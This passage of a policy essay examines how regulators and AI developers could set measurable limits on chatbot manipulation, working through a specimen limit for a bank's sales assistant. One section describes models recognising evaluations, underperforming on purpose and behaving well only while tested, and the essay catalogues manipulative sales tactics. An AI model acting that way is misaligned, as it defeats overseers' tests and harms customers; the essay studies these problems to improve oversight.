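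Google, by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations to track it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to add harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory.

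DeepMind's own experiments show how hard these words would be to apply. On public policy, Gemini with orders to manipulate persuaded 18 percentage points more people than written cards did. One tester could call that a substantial change, while another could object that Gemini did almost as well without such orders. The framework has no number to decide between them, and Google accepts that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

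Google also sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model crosses one but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, it may move the threshold. That is reasonable for an early warning, but it means that crossing the threshold doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. When Google assesses a model that has reached a critical level, it can also consider what other companies' public models can do, so a model might be acceptable only because a competitor had released a similar one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes much of it but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

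The EU asks for something closer to a measurement. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They may use different criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

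OpenAI has not published such a tier for manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the public summary of its policy under the Code, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but only an "exploratory" approach to manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. The EU's AI Office receives the full policy, which may include a tier that the public can't see.

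METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that the difficulty is a general one. METR filled in the tiers for other risks with concrete figures but left the one for manipulation blank, in August 2025 and again in November:

| Document | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three tiers, described in words with examples | None published |
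| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One level, in words | One exploratory level, in words |
| METR's template, November 2025 | Solves half of the hacking tasks that take a median expert 8 hours; a higher tier at 40 hours | "Risk tier: …" |

Hacking tasks suit a numerical threshold because the model either breaks in or it doesn't. Two testers who use the same tasks and put the same effort into getting the model to perform should get similar results. But METR warns that benchmark scores don't clearly map to real-world harm. The eight hours measure ability, and nobody knows how many additional damaging attacks a model at that level would lead to.

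Judgement can go against the developer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on expert assessments as well as test results, it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A company that treats doubt as a reason for caution can be stricter than a numerical limit would require, but outsiders have to trust it to do the same next time.

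### Numbers without measured harm behind them

California's law on companion chatbots and China's rules for human-like AI services require apps to remind users to take a break. Two inspectors with stopwatches would nearly always agree on whether an app shows a reminder on time, which is far better agreement than with any of the thresholds above.

The link between reminders and preventing harm is weak. None of the monthlong trials of chatbot use tested a reminder. If the harm builds up over months, as the trial that blocked AI assistants suggests, hours are the wrong unit for the interval between reminders. Like a warning label, and unlike a force limit, a reminder reduces the dose only if the user acts on it, and the most dependent users may be the least likely to.

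Still, a reminder costs almost nothing and is unlikely to hurt anyone. Regulators could also require companies to report how many users stop after seeing one, then vary the interval to see whether it matters.

Other numbers describe how bad an outcome has to be before a rule applies. OpenAI's governance framework covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. This threshold works for sorting risks, but testers can't measure a model against it before release.

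A numerical risk threshold combines the severity of an outcome with its probability. METR's template quotes an example from another framework, which sets a limit of a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice lets signatories express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate".

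Machine safety already has limits of this sort. Engineers can estimate how often a safety function will fail dangerously, because they know how often its parts fail. For manipulation, the estimate would rest on a chain of guesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million users, 1 per cent ask it about their savings, 1 per cent of those are talked into a bad decision, and a tenth of those lose a sum that changes their life:

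10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 100 people

If each of the three shares could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 2,700. Two careful testers could put the same chatbot on opposite sides of almost any threshold in that range. The calculation would still be worth doing, because it shows which guess affects the result most and what to measure next.

### A specimen limit for manipulation

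A committee could try to write a limit for manipulation in the same form as the robot rule. The easiest product to start with is one that does a single job where experts can identify a bad outcome, such as an assistant that helps a bank's customers choose a savings product. The numbers here are only examples:

| Element | Robot rule | Specimen limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Onset of pain | The customer picks a product that is plainly worse for them, such as the same fund with a higher fee |
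| Dose | Force and pressure | Share of conversations with a listed technique: a false deadline, false scarcity, an invented endorsement or a false statement about cost or risk |
| Instrument | Plunger and volunteers | Simulated customers and a check against the bank's records, plus a trial with volunteers |
| Whom to protect | 75th percentile of pain thresholds | The age group that the assistant affects most |
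| Limit | 140 N on a clamped hand | At most 1% of conversations, and at most 5 extra customers in 100 choosing the worse product |
| Test | Measuring device in place of the hand | 3,000 simulated conversations, and a new trial after major changes |

The list contains only techniques that a tester can check against a record. Experts and an AI judge barely agreed on difficult cases of manipulation, but a tester can look in the bank's files to see whether an offer really ends on Friday.

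The limit needs two numbers, a count of manipulative techniques and a measure of how well customers choose, because nobody has linked the two. DeepMind's policy experiments suggest that a low count doesn't guarantee good choices, so the trial has to check customers' choices separately.

The simplest test would run 299 simulated conversations and pass the assistant only if it used no listed technique in any of them. An assistant whose true rate was 1 per cent of conversations would pass with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent. However, many assistants well below the limit would fail too. One with a true rate of 0.2 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of passing, so two testers would disagree about it roughly half the time.

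A longer test allows some failures and is just as strict at the limit. The assistant passes if at most 20 of 3,000 conversations contain a listed technique:

| True share of conversations with a listed technique | Two testers disagree: 299 conversations, none allowed | Two testers disagree: 3,000 conversations, 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 35% | 15% |
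| 0.7% | 21% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% |

Testers will always disagree about some products, but the longer test confines most of the disagreement to assistants near the limit. Simulated conversations are inexpensive to run, so a committee could ask for 30,000 and narrow the range further. The figures assume that both testers use the same kind of simulated customer. If one simulates anxious pensioners and the other impatient students, they could disagree however many conversations they run.

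**The trial with volunteers.** Suppose that 20 per cent of customers pick the worse product after talking to a neutral assistant. The bank wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its own assistant adds fewer than 5 percentage points. If the assistant in fact adds nothing, an 80 per cent chance of success requires this many people in each group:

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 790

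A stricter limit of 2 points raises the number to about 4,900 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 for one version of one product. That is about as many as took part in DeepMind's nine studies combined. Testing several age groups separately would multiply that total.

The specimen would suit assistants that sell insurance, loans or phone contracts, and perhaps shopping assistants. It would break down in several other places:

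- In politics, experts cannot identify the worse choice, so the effect has no definition.
- With companion chatbots, the harm may take months to appear. A committee could count guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye, but it couldn't set the permitted number from a short trial.
- A general chatbot talks about everything. King reports that success at manipulation in one domain did not predict success in another, so each subject would need its own trial.
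- The list misses manipulation by true statements. The Commission points out that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, accurate information can also mislead if the presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

As in the robot standard, the limit has to apply to the finished application, including any hidden instructions from the bank.

### What upsets a test

A robot that passes its test stays roughly the same until someone reprograms it or its parts wear out, but developers change chatbots frequently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was markedly more persuasive than the August 2024 version of the same name, so a test result from August would have been out of date by March.

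Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. To detect such gains, it looks at measures including the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. These might not detect an update that only made the model more charming, although Google may also run shorter versions of its risk tests. Under METR's stricter template, developers run lighter tests after every phase of the later training. Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company in 2025 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

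Some models can also recognise a test. A gripper presses on a measuring device just as hard as on a hand, but a chatbot may behave better if it detects that its customer is simulated. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can, if prompted, recognise that they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when told to. Signatories of the Code of Practice must minimise the risk of such deception in their tests. The European Commission treats a system that suspends bad behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards as an example of a deceptive technique, which the AI Act may prohibit if significant harm is likely. To catch such a system, an authority would need a second test that the model doesn't recognise. For instance, inspectors could pose as ordinary customers, or the authority could sample real conversations with the customers' consent.

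Developers can also tune a product to the measure. With robots the committee wants this, because force causes the pain, so an installer who adds padding until the reading falls also makes the collision hurt less. But a developer who trains a chatbot to avoid every technique on a list may end up with one that makes customers feel guilty instead, if guilt isn't on the list. The chatbot's score would then improve without customers being any better off.

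Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to tune a model to them, but also harder to check the results. The Code of Practice calls for tests that other researchers can reproduce with the same data and code, and DeepMind has published the materials for its manipulation studies so that anyone can run them. This also lets anyone train a model on them. A sensible compromise, which the Code allows, is to give the test materials securely to the AI Office. An authority could also publish the method and write new, unpublished scenarios for each round.

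### Whether an imperfect number is better than none

The argument for adopting a number early is that it commits people in advance. A developer that decides what counts as "substantial" after seeing the results and planning the launch has every reason to set the threshold just above its own model's results. A number also gives outsiders something to criticise. Because ISO had published its pressure limits, the Magdeburg researchers could show that they were probably too high. Nobody can test Google's level for manipulation this way, because it has no number. Even an imperfect number can be useful. ISO's force limits were only preliminary, but engineers have designed robots around them since 2016.

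The same history supplies the best argument against setting a numerical limit. ISO kept the preliminary values in 2025, although better data existed by then. Changing a limit is expensive once companies have built products to meet it. A limit also permits whatever falls below it. A bank whose assistant uses false deadlines in 0.9 per cent of conversations could say it had met the limit, even though it has no good reason to use them at all. Developers might also work hard on the listed techniques and neglect the slow growth of dependence, for which there is no count.

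These objections are stronger for some harms than for others. A numerical limit seems worth setting now for a sales assistant that invents deadlines. The listed techniques are wrong in themselves, so limiting them does some good even if the limit's link to bad decisions is uncertain. The limit should apply only to the error that testing cannot rule out, and deliberate use should stay illegal however rare it is. For political persuasion and general chatbots, a numerical limit would be close to arbitrary, and the AI Act's vague wording is probably the better tool, despite the disagreements it causes.

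Without a measured limit, regulators could still require developers to run the same standard tests on every major release and publish the results. Different testers could then compare their results. Noise researchers collected survey answers in this way long before WHO Europe recommended its limits. The published results would also show whether chatbots are getting more manipulative from one version to the next, which is useful to know even if nobody agrees on how much manipulation is acceptable.
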